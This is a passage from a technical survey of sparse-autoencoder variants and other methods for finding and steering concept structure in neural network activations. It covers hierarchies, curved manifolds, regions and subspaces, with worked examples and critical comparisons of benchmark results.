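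The features were not always well matched. For example, a T-SAE feature for "Colorado or colon" was paired with a public SAE feature for Ohio. The grader also judged each feature against its own description, which put the public SAE at a disadvantage because its descriptions were more specific, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison didn't include prompting or difference-of-means vectors, so it shows only that T-SAE features steer better than some other SAE features.

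The proposed explanation for the result is plausible and useful. Steering usually adds the same vector at every token. A feature for one particular word almost never fires on fifty tokens in a row, so forcing it to do so creates a sequence of activations that natural text rarely produces. A feature for a topic often stays active that long. An edit can therefore be unnatural over time even if each edited activation looks natural, and a curve fitted to single activations would not detect this.

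Splitting activations this way could help people match an edit to the concept they want to change. To change the topic or tone, they could edit the slow part at every token and leave the fast part alone to preserve the model's information about the current word. To change a single word or fact, they could edit the fast part at one token. Neither paper tests this directly.

Editing with Temporal Feature Analysis would also have some practical difficulties. Changing the slow part at one token in layer 12 does not affect the layer-12 activations at later tokens, because those are computed from lower layers. The editor would have to repeat the change at each token. The current activation also determines which earlier tokens the method averages, so an edit to the fast part can change the slow part when the method encodes the activation again. The slow code is also dense, so there may be no single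 feature to increase, and the editor would need another way to find the concept within it.

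## How can an autoencoder be built for hierarchies and curved surfaces?

The temporal methods change what an autoencoder assumes about neighbouring tokens, but their features are still single directions. They split a concept that forms a tree or a curve into separate directions, and researchers have to work out afterwards which ones belong together. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 build the grouping into the model instead. Each design assumes a particular kind of structure, which limits what it can find.

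### Why hierarchies cause trouble

Every dog is an animal, so whenever a "dog" feature fires, an "animal" feature should fire too. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so an SAE can learn one direction for "animal and dog" together and leave the "animal" feature inactive on dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "animal" feature still looks like an animal detector, but it doesn't fire where a more specific feature already includes "animal". If someone suppressed it to stop a model from writing about animals, the model might still write about dogs.

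Arranging a dictionary as a tree predates the SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that Jenatton and colleagues studied the idea in classical sparse coding.

### Subtracting and looking again

In 2024 Park and colleagues found that language models tend to put parent and child concepts in perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level can overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, call this conditional orthogonality and build an SAE around it. Their matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, encodes an activation in four steps:

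1. Start with the whole activation (minus a constant offset) as the remainder.
2. Compare the remainder with every direction in the dictionary, and pick the one with the largest dot product.
3. Record that dot product as the feature's strength, and subtract the feature's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

A standard SAE scores every feature once, from the original activation. Suppose the activation for a dog is 2·animal + 1·dog, where the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary also has a direction for "plant", which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "animal" and is perpendicular to "dog".

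| Feature | Score on the activation | Score after subtracting "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 | 0 |
| Plant | 1.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |

A one-pass encoder that scores features this way and keeps the top two picks "animal" and "plant" and misses "dog". Matching pursuit picks "animal" first, which removes the reason for picking "plant", and then picks "dog". The same happens if the competing feature is from the lower level, such as an "oak" direction that overlaps with "animal".

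A trained SAE can avoid some of these mistakes, because its encoder weights don't have to match its dictionary directions. But it can't cancel every overlap when the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions.

Matching pursuit gets the strengths of a parent and child wrong if they overlap. If "dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "animal", the encoder would still find both concepts, but the first step would give "animal" a strength of 2.6 instead of 2, and the second would give "dog" 0.64 instead of 1. Each step only guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just subtracted, though Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

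The main test used 20 artificial concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When concepts at the same level overlapped only a little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs suffered from absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from one another. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities within them. With much more overlap, the MP-SAE failed too. At the most extreme overlap, it kept the levels apart but lost the similarities within them.

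Costa and colleagues then trained MP-SAEs on four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. With the same number of active features, the MP-SAEs explained more of the variance than the other SAEs. This is weak evidence of hierarchy, since a better search procedure should also improve reconstruction with a flat dictionary. The result on CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, is more interesting. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for images and text, while many MP-SAE features responded to both.

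After training, the user can activate more features in an MP-SAE without ever raising the reconstruction error. TopK SAEs can get worse when the number of active features differs from the number in training. But an MP-SAE is slower, because it has to search the dictionary again for every feature it adds. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, tests the design only on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits.

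An MP-SAE doesn't record which feature is the parent of which. Each feature is still one direction, so it takes several features to represent a curve. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

### A dictionary inside each feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build parent and child concepts explicitly into the autoencoder. They also start from the findings of Park and colleagues, in which a category such as "dog" has a direction for being a dog and a small subspace where the breeds are the corners of a flat-sided shape. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a vector for "corgi, given dog".

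Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, works as follows:

1. A TopK SAE picks 32 parent features.
2. For each active parent, a matrix maps the activation into a subspace with 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. A tiny SAE in that subspace, with 16 or 64 sub-features, keeps only the strongest one.
4. A second matrix maps the result back to the full space, and the H-SAE adds it to the parent's contribution.

The training loss also penalises the error the parents make without their sub-features, at a tenth of the weight, so the parents have to be useful by themselves.

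The extra features add very little computation, because the H-SAE runs only the sub-dictionaries of active parents. With about 16,000 parents, 16 sub-features per parent and activations of 2,304 dimensions, comparing an activation with every parent takes about 37 million multiplications, and the active sub-dictionaries add only about 0.6 million. Storage increases much more, because the matrices for all the subspaces make the H-SAE about five times as large as its top level alone.

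Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on multilingual Wikipedia articles. With 64 sub-features per parent, an H-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times the computation. It also had less absorption on a task about the first letters of words, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

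They also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the last token. The H-SAE shared modestly more features across languages than the standard SAE did. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE, while English and German versions shared 3.3 and 2.5.

It is less clear whether the H-SAE found hierarchies that the model uses. The evidence that it did is that many of the groups make sense. For example, a "question word" parent has sub-features for "what", "where" and "who", and a "Bay Area" parent has one for Stanford. Other groups look less like categories. A "marriage" parent includes divorce, and another parent groups words that sound like "pay", with a sub-feature for the token "Pey". The fact that sub-features fire only when their parent does is not evidence that the model uses these hierarchies,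 because the H-SAE is built to work that way.

The architecture also rules out some hierarchies. It has only two levels, and each active parent can use only one sub-feature at a time. Each sub-feature also belongs to a single parent, so Stanford, which is both a place in the Bay Area and a university, would need a separate sub-feature under each. *Digging Deeper* (2026) lets several sub-features of the same parent fire together.

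In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) look for parent and child features within a single dictionary. Earlier work identified such pairs by checking that the child fires only when the parent does. This check can mislead, since a feature for English text would fire on nearly every English sentence about dogs without being the parent of "dog" in any useful sense. Tree SAEs add a condition on how the two features contribute to the reconstruction, and Cao and colleagues report that this type of SAE learns hierarchical pairs much better than existing ones.

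### Blocks instead of directions

An H-SAE gives each parent a subspace but picks only one sub-feature from it, which suits discrete categories such as dog breeds better than continuous quantities such as temperature. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subspaces but removes the need to pick one sub-feature. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of *b* directions and limit the number of active blocks. In the simplest version, a linear encoder gives each block a vector of *b* numbers, which may be negative, and the length of this vector is the block's strength. The featurizer keeps all the numbers in the *k* strongest blocks and sets the rest to zero.

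A block with *b* = 2 could represent the whole circle of months. January might be (1, 0), April (0, 1) and July (−1, 0). Every month's vector has length 1, so the same block stays active for all of them, and its two numbers give the month. The block is designed to produce this compact capture. Its numbers need to be able to go negative, because a ReLU would restrict them to a quarter of the plane.

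The design also follows from a prior, as the sparsity penalty of a standard SAE does. If each shape is either absent or equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own subspace, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a penalty that depends only on the number of active blocks, not on the positions inside them.

Fel and colleagues tested this on sums of known shapes, such as circles and spheres. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. Three versions of the design scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored 0.53. This comparison favors the blocks, since a single SAE direction cannot reconstruct a circle and the data fit the blocks' assumption exactly. The scores of two other methods are more informative. SMixAE, another design with multi-dimensional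 features, rose from 0.71 to 0.85 once it could use negative numbers and select whole blocks. A method based on Gaussian regions scored 0.38 because it assumes that each activation comes from a single region.

Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Reconstruction error wouldn't work for this, because larger blocks always reduce it. Listing which 32 of 32,768 directions are active takes about 362 bits. If those directions come in 8,192 blocks of four, listing the eight active blocks takes only about 89. But larger blocks also require more numbers per block, so the total is lowest at an intermediate size. For DINOv3, an image model, that size was two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

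A typical concept in DINOv3 may not have three dimensions, because a block could also use three dimensions to hold three one-dimensional concepts that rarely occur together. Engels and colleagues would call this a mixture, and it would save bits in the same way as a single three-dimensional concept.

The best evidence that blocks can recover a single shape comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with well-known neurons that detect curved lines. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as do the SAE features found later. One 16-dimensional block, by contrast, stayed active for every orientation. As the line turned through a full circle, the block's output traced a loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The wave that repeats twice explains why some families of these neurons can't distinguish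 a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

Fel and colleagues also edited blocks in SDXL, a text-to-image model. They asked for a picture of a pretzel and set the "pretzel" block to different values that had occurred in real activations. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a grid of points to the activations in the relevant block and generated an image at each point, and neighbouring points gave similar images.

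These pictures show that the blocks affect the output, but they come without quality or accuracy scores or a comparison with SAE features or straight-line edits. The claim that movement within the dense parts of a block stays on the manifold is based on the design's assumptions, not on a measurement.

A block also describes only the flat subspace that contains a curve. The block for the month circle includes the circle's empty centre, so anyone who wants to steer along the circle still has to fit a curve to it separately.

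Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language less well than images, citing the work on temporal structure as a reason. However, there is some evidence that subspaces help in language models. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replace each direction with a learned subspace whose number of dimensions can shrink during training. They report less absorption than with standard SAEs in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also prove that, with a fixed limit on active features, the number of directions needed to reconstruct a feature accurately can grow exponentially with the feature's dimension.

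### Features with curved boundaries

A feature can also respond to a curved surface directly. Dooms and Gauderis introduced bilinear autoencoders for this purpose in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, develop the design and apply it to Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. A feature's strength is a quadratic function of the activation *h*:

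z = λ₁(v₁·h)² + λ₂(v₂·h)² + …

where the *v*'s are directions and the λ's can be positive or negative. A level set is the set of activations that give the same value of *z*. For an ordinary linear feature, the level sets are flat. With two perpendicular directions of length 1 and both λ's equal to 1, *z* is the squared distance from the centre of a plane, so its level sets in that plane are circles. For a circle of months with radius 1, *z* is 1 at every month, 0 at the centre, and 4 at twice the radius. If λ₂ is −1 instead, the level sets are hyperbolas, and the feature responds to "v₁ but not v₂".

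The autoencoder rebuilds the table of all products hᵢhⱼ between pairs of coordinates of the activation *h*, rather than *h* itself. The rebuilt table is a sum of a few simple tables, one for each active feature. An activation with 1,000 dimensions has a million such products, but the training procedure can calculate the error without writing them all out.

Squaring loses the sign, so *h* and −*h* produce the same table. If an activation contained only the month circle, centred on zero, the autoencoder could not distinguish January from July. Even when the activation contains other information, a feature whose level set is the circle has the same value for every month. To find the month, the analyst has to project the activation onto the feature's directions.

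Dooms and colleagues compared three versions of the autoencoder. The first uses one direction per feature, the second combines a few directions from a shared list, and the third can use any number of directions. Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen, reconstruction improved from the first version to the second and again to the third. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the typical feature in the second version. The third version used nearly all the available dimensions for most features. Low-dimensional shapes therefore appeared only when the design encouraged them, which weakens the result as evidence that such shapes are common in the model.

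Some features are still interesting. One arranges uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another groups tokens related to the United States into small clusters, with no smooth curve between them.

The features also changed with the training settings. When autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, their individual features agreed by 15–50%, while their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. As in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of SAEs, the subspace agreement is to be expected, because models that reconstruct the same activations well should agree on the overall subspace.

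Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work. They hope the equations for the surfaces will guarantee that edits stay on the manifold, but the equations alone can't do this. A level set contains every activation with a given value of *z*, including many that the network would never produce. The circle feature, for example, doesn't restrict the part of the activation outside its plane.

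### Sums of bounded regions

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that concepts are bounded regions, whereas blocks and quadratic features put no limit on how far a concept can extend. They studied DINOv2, which splits an image into patches and computes an activation for each. In their example, the activation for a patch showing a rabbit is the sum of three points, one from a region of animals, one from a region of positions in the image, and one from a region of depths. Each region is the convex hull of a few prototypes, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum, so the proposal is known as the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

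SpaDE also uses weighted averages of prototypes, but only one average per activation, whereas the Minkowski version adds several together.

Part of the argument is that an attention block's output is always a sum of points from convex hulls. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that add up to 1, and the block adds up these outputs. But the vectors are different for every image, so this doesn't show that the network reuses a fixed set of prototypes across images. DINOv2's training is a better reason to expect prototypes, because it compares images using two lists of 128,000 learned prototypes.

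Fel and colleagues (2025) also found that the patches of a single image lie on a smooth, low-dimensional shape, even after they removed position information. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with many other kinds of smooth shape.

Another difficulty is that a Minkowski sum doesn't determine its parts. If you add any vector to every animal prototype and subtract it from every position prototype, all the sums stay the same. This ambiguity is fairly harmless for steering, because the difference between the "rabbit" and "dog" prototypes doesn't change.

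Other ambiguities are worse, because even the number of concepts can be unclear. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one upside down, but also of three line segments, so the same set of activations could come from two concepts with three prototypes each or from three concepts with two prototypes each. Even when the prototypes are known, a point may split in more than one way. If two concepts both run from 0 to 1 along the same line, a total of 1 could be 1 + 0, 0 + 1 or ½ + ½. The split is unique if the prototypes are fixed and the regions lie in independent subspaces, but that is an extra assumption.

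If the hypothesis is right, pushing an activation along a fixed direction should eventually take it out of the region, while moving it towards a prototype should not. Fel and colleagues illustrate this prediction with a diagram. To test it, someone editing the activation would first have to choose one of the possible decompositions.

### How the designs compare

None of these designs has yet been shown to control a network better than a standard SAE. Their tests mostly measure reconstruction or how well features match known concepts, and only the block-sparse work includes edits guided by the shape of a concept.

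| Design | Assumed shape | Training cost | Scale tested | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SAE (Costa and colleagues) | Directions in levels, perpendicular across levels | One search of the dictionary per active feature | Four image models, with about 25 billion training tokens for DINOv2 | None in the main experiments |
| H-SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Parent direction plus one child in a small subspace | Slightly more computation than its top level alone, but several times the storage | A billion activations from Gemma 2 2B | Replacing activations with reconstructions, but no steering test |
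| Block-sparse featurizer (Fel and colleagues, 2026) | Sum of shapes, each in its own small flat subspace | One encoding pass, as in a standard SAE | InceptionV1, DINOv3 and SDXL | Image edits in SDXL, without scores |
| Bilinear autoencoder (Dooms and colleagues) | Quadratic surfaces, such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids | Must fit products of coordinates, with a shortcut to avoid listing them | Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters) | Left to future work |
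| Minkowski hypothesis (Fel and colleagues, 2025) | Sum of convex hulls of prototypes | A hypothesis, not an autoencoder design | DINOv2, studied with a 32,000-feature SAE | Proposed with a diagram |

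## Can activations be described by regions instead of directions?

Most of the autoencoders above rebuild an activation by adding up contributions from a dictionary that covers the whole activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) instead divide the space into regions, find the region an activation belongs to, and describe how the activation differs from that region's centroid. They also measure whether this helps with control, which the papers on most of the other designs don't do.

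### Factor analysis

Their method builds on factor analysis, an old statistical technique that explains the correlations in a cloud of data by a few hidden factors. It models each point as

h = Wz + ε

where *z* is a short list of factor values, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The columns of the matrix *W*, known as loadings, give the amount by which each coordinate of *h* changes when a factor changes. The last term, ε, is noise, which is independent in each coordinate. The cloud is then a stretched Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances.

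PCA also finds a low-dimensional subspace, but factor analysis gives every point a probability, so we can estimate which of several clouds a point probably came from. Rotating the factors doesn't change the covariance, so the data can determine the subspace that the loadings span but not the individual loadings.

The noise term gives each coordinate of the residual stream its own noise level. This is a slightly odd choice, because those coordinates have no special meaning and a rotated copy of the same network would get a somewhat different fit.

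### Many regions

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, combined several of these models, so that one procedure sorts the points into clusters and finds a low-dimensional description of each cluster. In a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), region *k* has a weight πₖ, a centroid μₖ and its own loadings Wₖ. The density of activations is

p(h) = Σ πₖ · N(h | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

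where N(h | μ, C) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance *C*. Using only a few loadings saves a lot of space. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance would take about 8.4 million numbers per region, while ten loadings take about 41,000.

The probability that an activation came from region *k* is the region's responsibility for it:

rₖ(h) = πₖ · N(h | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ) / Σⱼ πⱼ · N(h | μⱼ, WⱼWⱼᵀ + Ψ)

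The regions' responsibilities for an activation depend on their shapes as well as their distances from it. Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 3). Both have a single loading of (3, 0), which stretches them horizontally, and a noise variance of 1. The point (4, 0) is closer to the second centroid, but it lies along the first region's direction of stretch, so the first region has about 98% of the responsibility for it.

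The mixture then approximates the activation as

h ≈ Σ rₖ(h) · (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ), with ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

When one region has nearly all the responsibility, this reduces to one centroid plus one offset. In the example, the first region's estimate of *z* is 1.2, which gives an offset of (3.6, 0). The remaining 0.4 is noise under the model.

### The regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B (layers 8 and 22) and Gemma 2 2B (layers 6 and 18), using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region. The researchers chose the starting centroids with k-means, a standard clustering method, then used gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible.

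One region in Llama covers film and television genres. To see what its parts represent, the researchers edited an activation with each part and listed the next tokens that became more likely.

| Edit | Examples of promoted tokens |
|---|---|
| Move towards the centroid | thriller, horror, sitcom, romance, comedy |
| Add the first loading | fantasy, tale, RPG, adventure |
| Add the second loading | sitcom, television, series, show |
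| Add the third loading | detective, espionage, spy, thriller |

An activation from a spy film review might then be the genre centroid plus a multiple of the third loading. Single loadings match subgenres partly by luck, since any rotation of the loadings would fit the activations equally well.

The genre region is broad. Other regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", where the loadings separate uses like "National Football League" from names of committees and historic registers. GPT-5-mini labelled 50 regions from each mixture. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. The researchers infer that Gemma's activations cluster more by token and Llama's more by meaning. They also report that broad regions tend to vary in meaning and narrow ones in grammar or formatting. This last finding is less certain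 because human annotators agreed poorly on how to classify the loadings (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A larger concept can take up several neighbouring regions. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a wider neighbourhood of emotions. A mixture model could cover a curve in the same way, with a chain of flat patches. But each patch has its own axes, and the model has no coordinate that runs from one patch to the next, so moving around a circle of months would still require joining the patches.

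The bigger limitation is that the mixture model draws each activation from a single region, while activations in a language model usually combine several concepts. Like SpaDE, the mixture model may therefore need a separate region for each combination of weekday and colour, or a separate copy of the colour subspace inside each weekday region. The Gaussian regions that Fel and colleagues tested on sums of shapes did poorly for the same reason.

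### Comparing the parts with SAE features

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people could interpret. For 50 activations per method, they added up the lengths of all the parts and calculated the share that came from interpretable ones. That share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs.

This exaggerates the difference. The annotators judged an offset by whether it placed the activation among others with a shared concept, while a language model judged SAE features by whether their existing labels fit the context. A feature can have a real role that its label misses, as in the rhyme example. The measure also favours centroids. A centroid is an absolute position, so it includes what all activations share, which makes it long. An SAE can put that shared part in its constant bias term, which the measure ignores.

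Results were more even on reconstruction, where the largest mixture had lower error than the SAEs in two of the four layers (4.48 against 4.60 at layer 18 of Gemma, and 0.004 against 0.023 at layer 8 of Llama) and higher error in the other two. These figures contradict the study's text, which describes SAEs as more accurate in every setting. Mixtures should do worst on text unlike their training data, because they have to assign an unfamiliar activation to some region even if none fits.

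### Finding where a variable is stored

To control one property of a model's behaviour, we need to find the part of the activation that holds it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for finding this part. It works by swapping part of the activation between two prompts.

In the multiple-choice task (MCQA), a prompt might say that a box is brown and offer the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The variable is the position of the correct answer, here fourth. Suppose a second prompt has its correct answer second and labels its options with different letters. If we copy only the position into the first prompt, the model should answer B. If it gives the second prompt's letter instead, we have copied the answer itself. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer. Shafran and colleagues also used tasks from RAVEL, a dataset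 where the variables are facts such as a city's continent, country or language.

Principal components, SAE features and regions aren't matched to these variables in advance, so the benchmark uses labelled examples to learn which components, features or regions to swap. The DBM column below gives results for the same selection method applied to the activation's raw coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the subspace itself.

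| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
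| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MCQA position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAEs in every row, and it slightly beats DAS on continents. On MCQA, DAS scores 12 to 21 points higher than the mixture, and in Llama even PCA does better than the mixture. Other supervised methods may do better than DAS, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this kind of test from methods that use nonlinear functions.

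The comparison with SAEs is not quite fair. The mixtures in the table are smaller than the ones described above. For each layer, Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training prompts, and they report results for the best combination of settings. The SAEs were public ones that other researchers had trained on general text.

It is also unclear how much the regions contribute. Two further experiments bear on this:

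- Centroids only: with the offsets removed from the candidates, the scores for Gemma hardly changed on RAVEL (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39.
- A single region: one factor analyser with the same number of loadings as each region matched the mixture on RAVEL, but scored only about 35 on MCQA in both models.

The researchers conclude from the first experiment that a city's continent is represented mainly by which region the activation is in, while the position of an answer is a finer distinction within a region. But using a single region worked just as well, even though every activation then has the same centroid and all the information about the continent must be in the offset. The continent seems to be represented equally well by a region or a set of directions, and the benchmark gives no reason to prefer regions.

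They take the second experiment as evidence that harder variables need local structure. The single analyser could instead have scored low on MCQA because it had at most 50 directions, while the mixture had thousands. PCA also has no regions, yet it scored 78 and 74. A better comparison would give the single analyser as many directions as the whole mixture.

A low score on this benchmark can also mean that the researchers proposed the wrong variable. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models store a "carry the one" variable when adding two-digit numbers. DAS reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama, which is less surprising if Llama adds with circles, as Feucht and colleagues found.

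### Steering towards a centroid

A region gives two ways to edit an activation:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

h′ = h + Wv

The first moves the activation a fraction α of the way to the centroid. The second adds an offset in the region's subspace, using the chosen factor values *v*.

Unlike linear steering, moving towards a centroid can't overshoot as long as α is at most 1. But the path is still straight, so if the activations lie on a circle, it can cut across the inside. The edit also shrinks everything else in the activation. At α = 0.5, it halves whatever the activation contained about the current text and adds half of the region's average.

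To test the first edit, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that", edited the activations, and let the models write up to 50 tokens. They compared 250 randomly chosen centroids with 250 SAE features and with difference-of-means vectors for the features' concepts. Following AxBench, a steering benchmark, they had GPT-4o-mini score the text for how well it expressed the concept and for fluency, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They used the best strength for each centroid or vector.

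Centroids beat both SAE features and difference-of-means vectors in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama. Layer 8 of Llama was an exception, even though the mixture's reconstruction was furthest ahead of the SAE's there, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee good steering. In Gemma, centroids also expressed their concepts about as strongly as prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns its edit from labelled examples, but those two methods produced more fluent text.

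Steering with centroids outperformed steering with SAE features because the output expressed the concept more strongly. In Gemma, the output was less fluent with centroids, averaging 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAE features. Mixtures with more regions did not consistently steer better, perhaps because the extra regions mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones.

In a smaller test on Gemma, adding the centroid like an ordinary steering vector, instead of moving activations towards it, cut the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. This is decent evidence that a centroid works as a point to move towards and not as a direction. For SAE features, adding the feature scored 0.195 and moving towards it scored 0.177, a difference too small to mean much with 100 features.

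The main problem with the comparison is that the centroids were tested on different concepts from the SAE features and difference-of-means vectors. A language model wrote each centroid's target description from the region's most typical contexts. The SAE features' descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and were based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The difference-of-means vectors used the SAE descriptions too, with 72 examples of each concept and 72 neutral ones. A centroid could therefore score higher because it steers better, because its description is more accurate, or because a theme like "film genres" is easier to work into a sentence than a narrow SAE concept. Training difference-of-means vectors on the centroids' descriptions would help separate these explanations.

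The prompt also contains almost no information to preserve, so this test would not reveal whether halving the rest of the activation could make the model lose track of a question it was answering.

Shafran and colleagues did not score the second edit, but their examples suggest it can refine a topic. In a Llama region about organs, the centroid promotes words like "liver" and "kidneys", and one loading promotes words about the brain. They note that a loading often works on activations outside its region. This is convenient for steering, but it suggests those loadings behave like ordinary global directions.

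### Splitting the dimensions instead

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the dimensions of the space into perpendicular subspaces rather than assigning each activation to one region. Every activation has a position in every subspace, so one subspace could represent the weekday and another the colour, without needing a region for every combination.

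They expect such subspaces to exist because some concepts exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, so the directions for different previous tokens can overlap without much harm. The directions for concepts that often occur together need to be closer to perpendicular. Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature active per group, and the network did put the two groups in perpendicular subspaces.

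Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, finds the subspaces without labels:

1. Rotate the activation space and divide the rotated coordinates into blocks of equal size.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbour within each block, using only that block's coordinates.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. Regularly estimate the mutual information between blocks, merge any two that share too much, and continue until no such pair is left.

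Neighbour distances matter because a correct block represents only a few possibilities. If one block holds the weekday, every Monday activation has other Monday activations close by, whatever the colour. If each block mixes part of the weekday with part of the colour, a close neighbour must match in both weekday and colour, so the distances are larger.

In GPT-2 small, the method found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn then ran five tests based on known mechanisms in the model. In each test, they swapped one subspace at a time between prompts and measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if only one matters. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of similar SAE features and 0.21 for random subspaces.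 They chose the method's settings using the same tests, which probably raised its score a little. When the scores were not adjusted for subspace size, the SAE groups did better on two of the five tests.

The subspaces are also coarse. Each block starts with at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2's 768 dimensions can be divided into at most 24 blocks. A language model presumably represents many more variables than that, and a variable that needs few dimensions, such as sentiment, would have to share a block with something else.

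Even so, some of these large blocks are useful for control. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts which stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. The model repeated the false claim about 60% of the time. When they replaced one 256-dimensional subspace at layer 11 with its values from prompts about an invented person, the model always repeated it. Using values from prompts that disrupted only copying from the text did not change how often the model gave the true answer. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying. The first edit could therefore suppress what the model remembered without affecting its ability to read the prompt. However, nobody has traced the full mechanism in Qwen, and the test covers only short factual answers.

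## How can the shape of a known concept be found with labelled data?

Unsupervised methods have to work out both which concepts a network represents and where it represents them. If the analyst already knows the concept, labelled inputs can specify it, and the method only has to find where it is represented. Supervised methods differ in how flexible a shape they can fit. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which did well on the benchmark described earlier, looks for a flat subspace. Other methods compare a list of candidate shapes or fit a smooth curve. More flexible methods can more easily fit a complicated concept, but they can also more easily "find" a structure that the network doesn't use.

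### Swapping a rotated subspace

DAS starts from a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, written as a small causal model in which a rule determines each variable from earlier ones. It tests the hypothesis with the same kind of swap as the benchmark, copying part of the activation from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. It then compares the output with the one the causal model predicts.

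Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "*p* and *q*", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden units:

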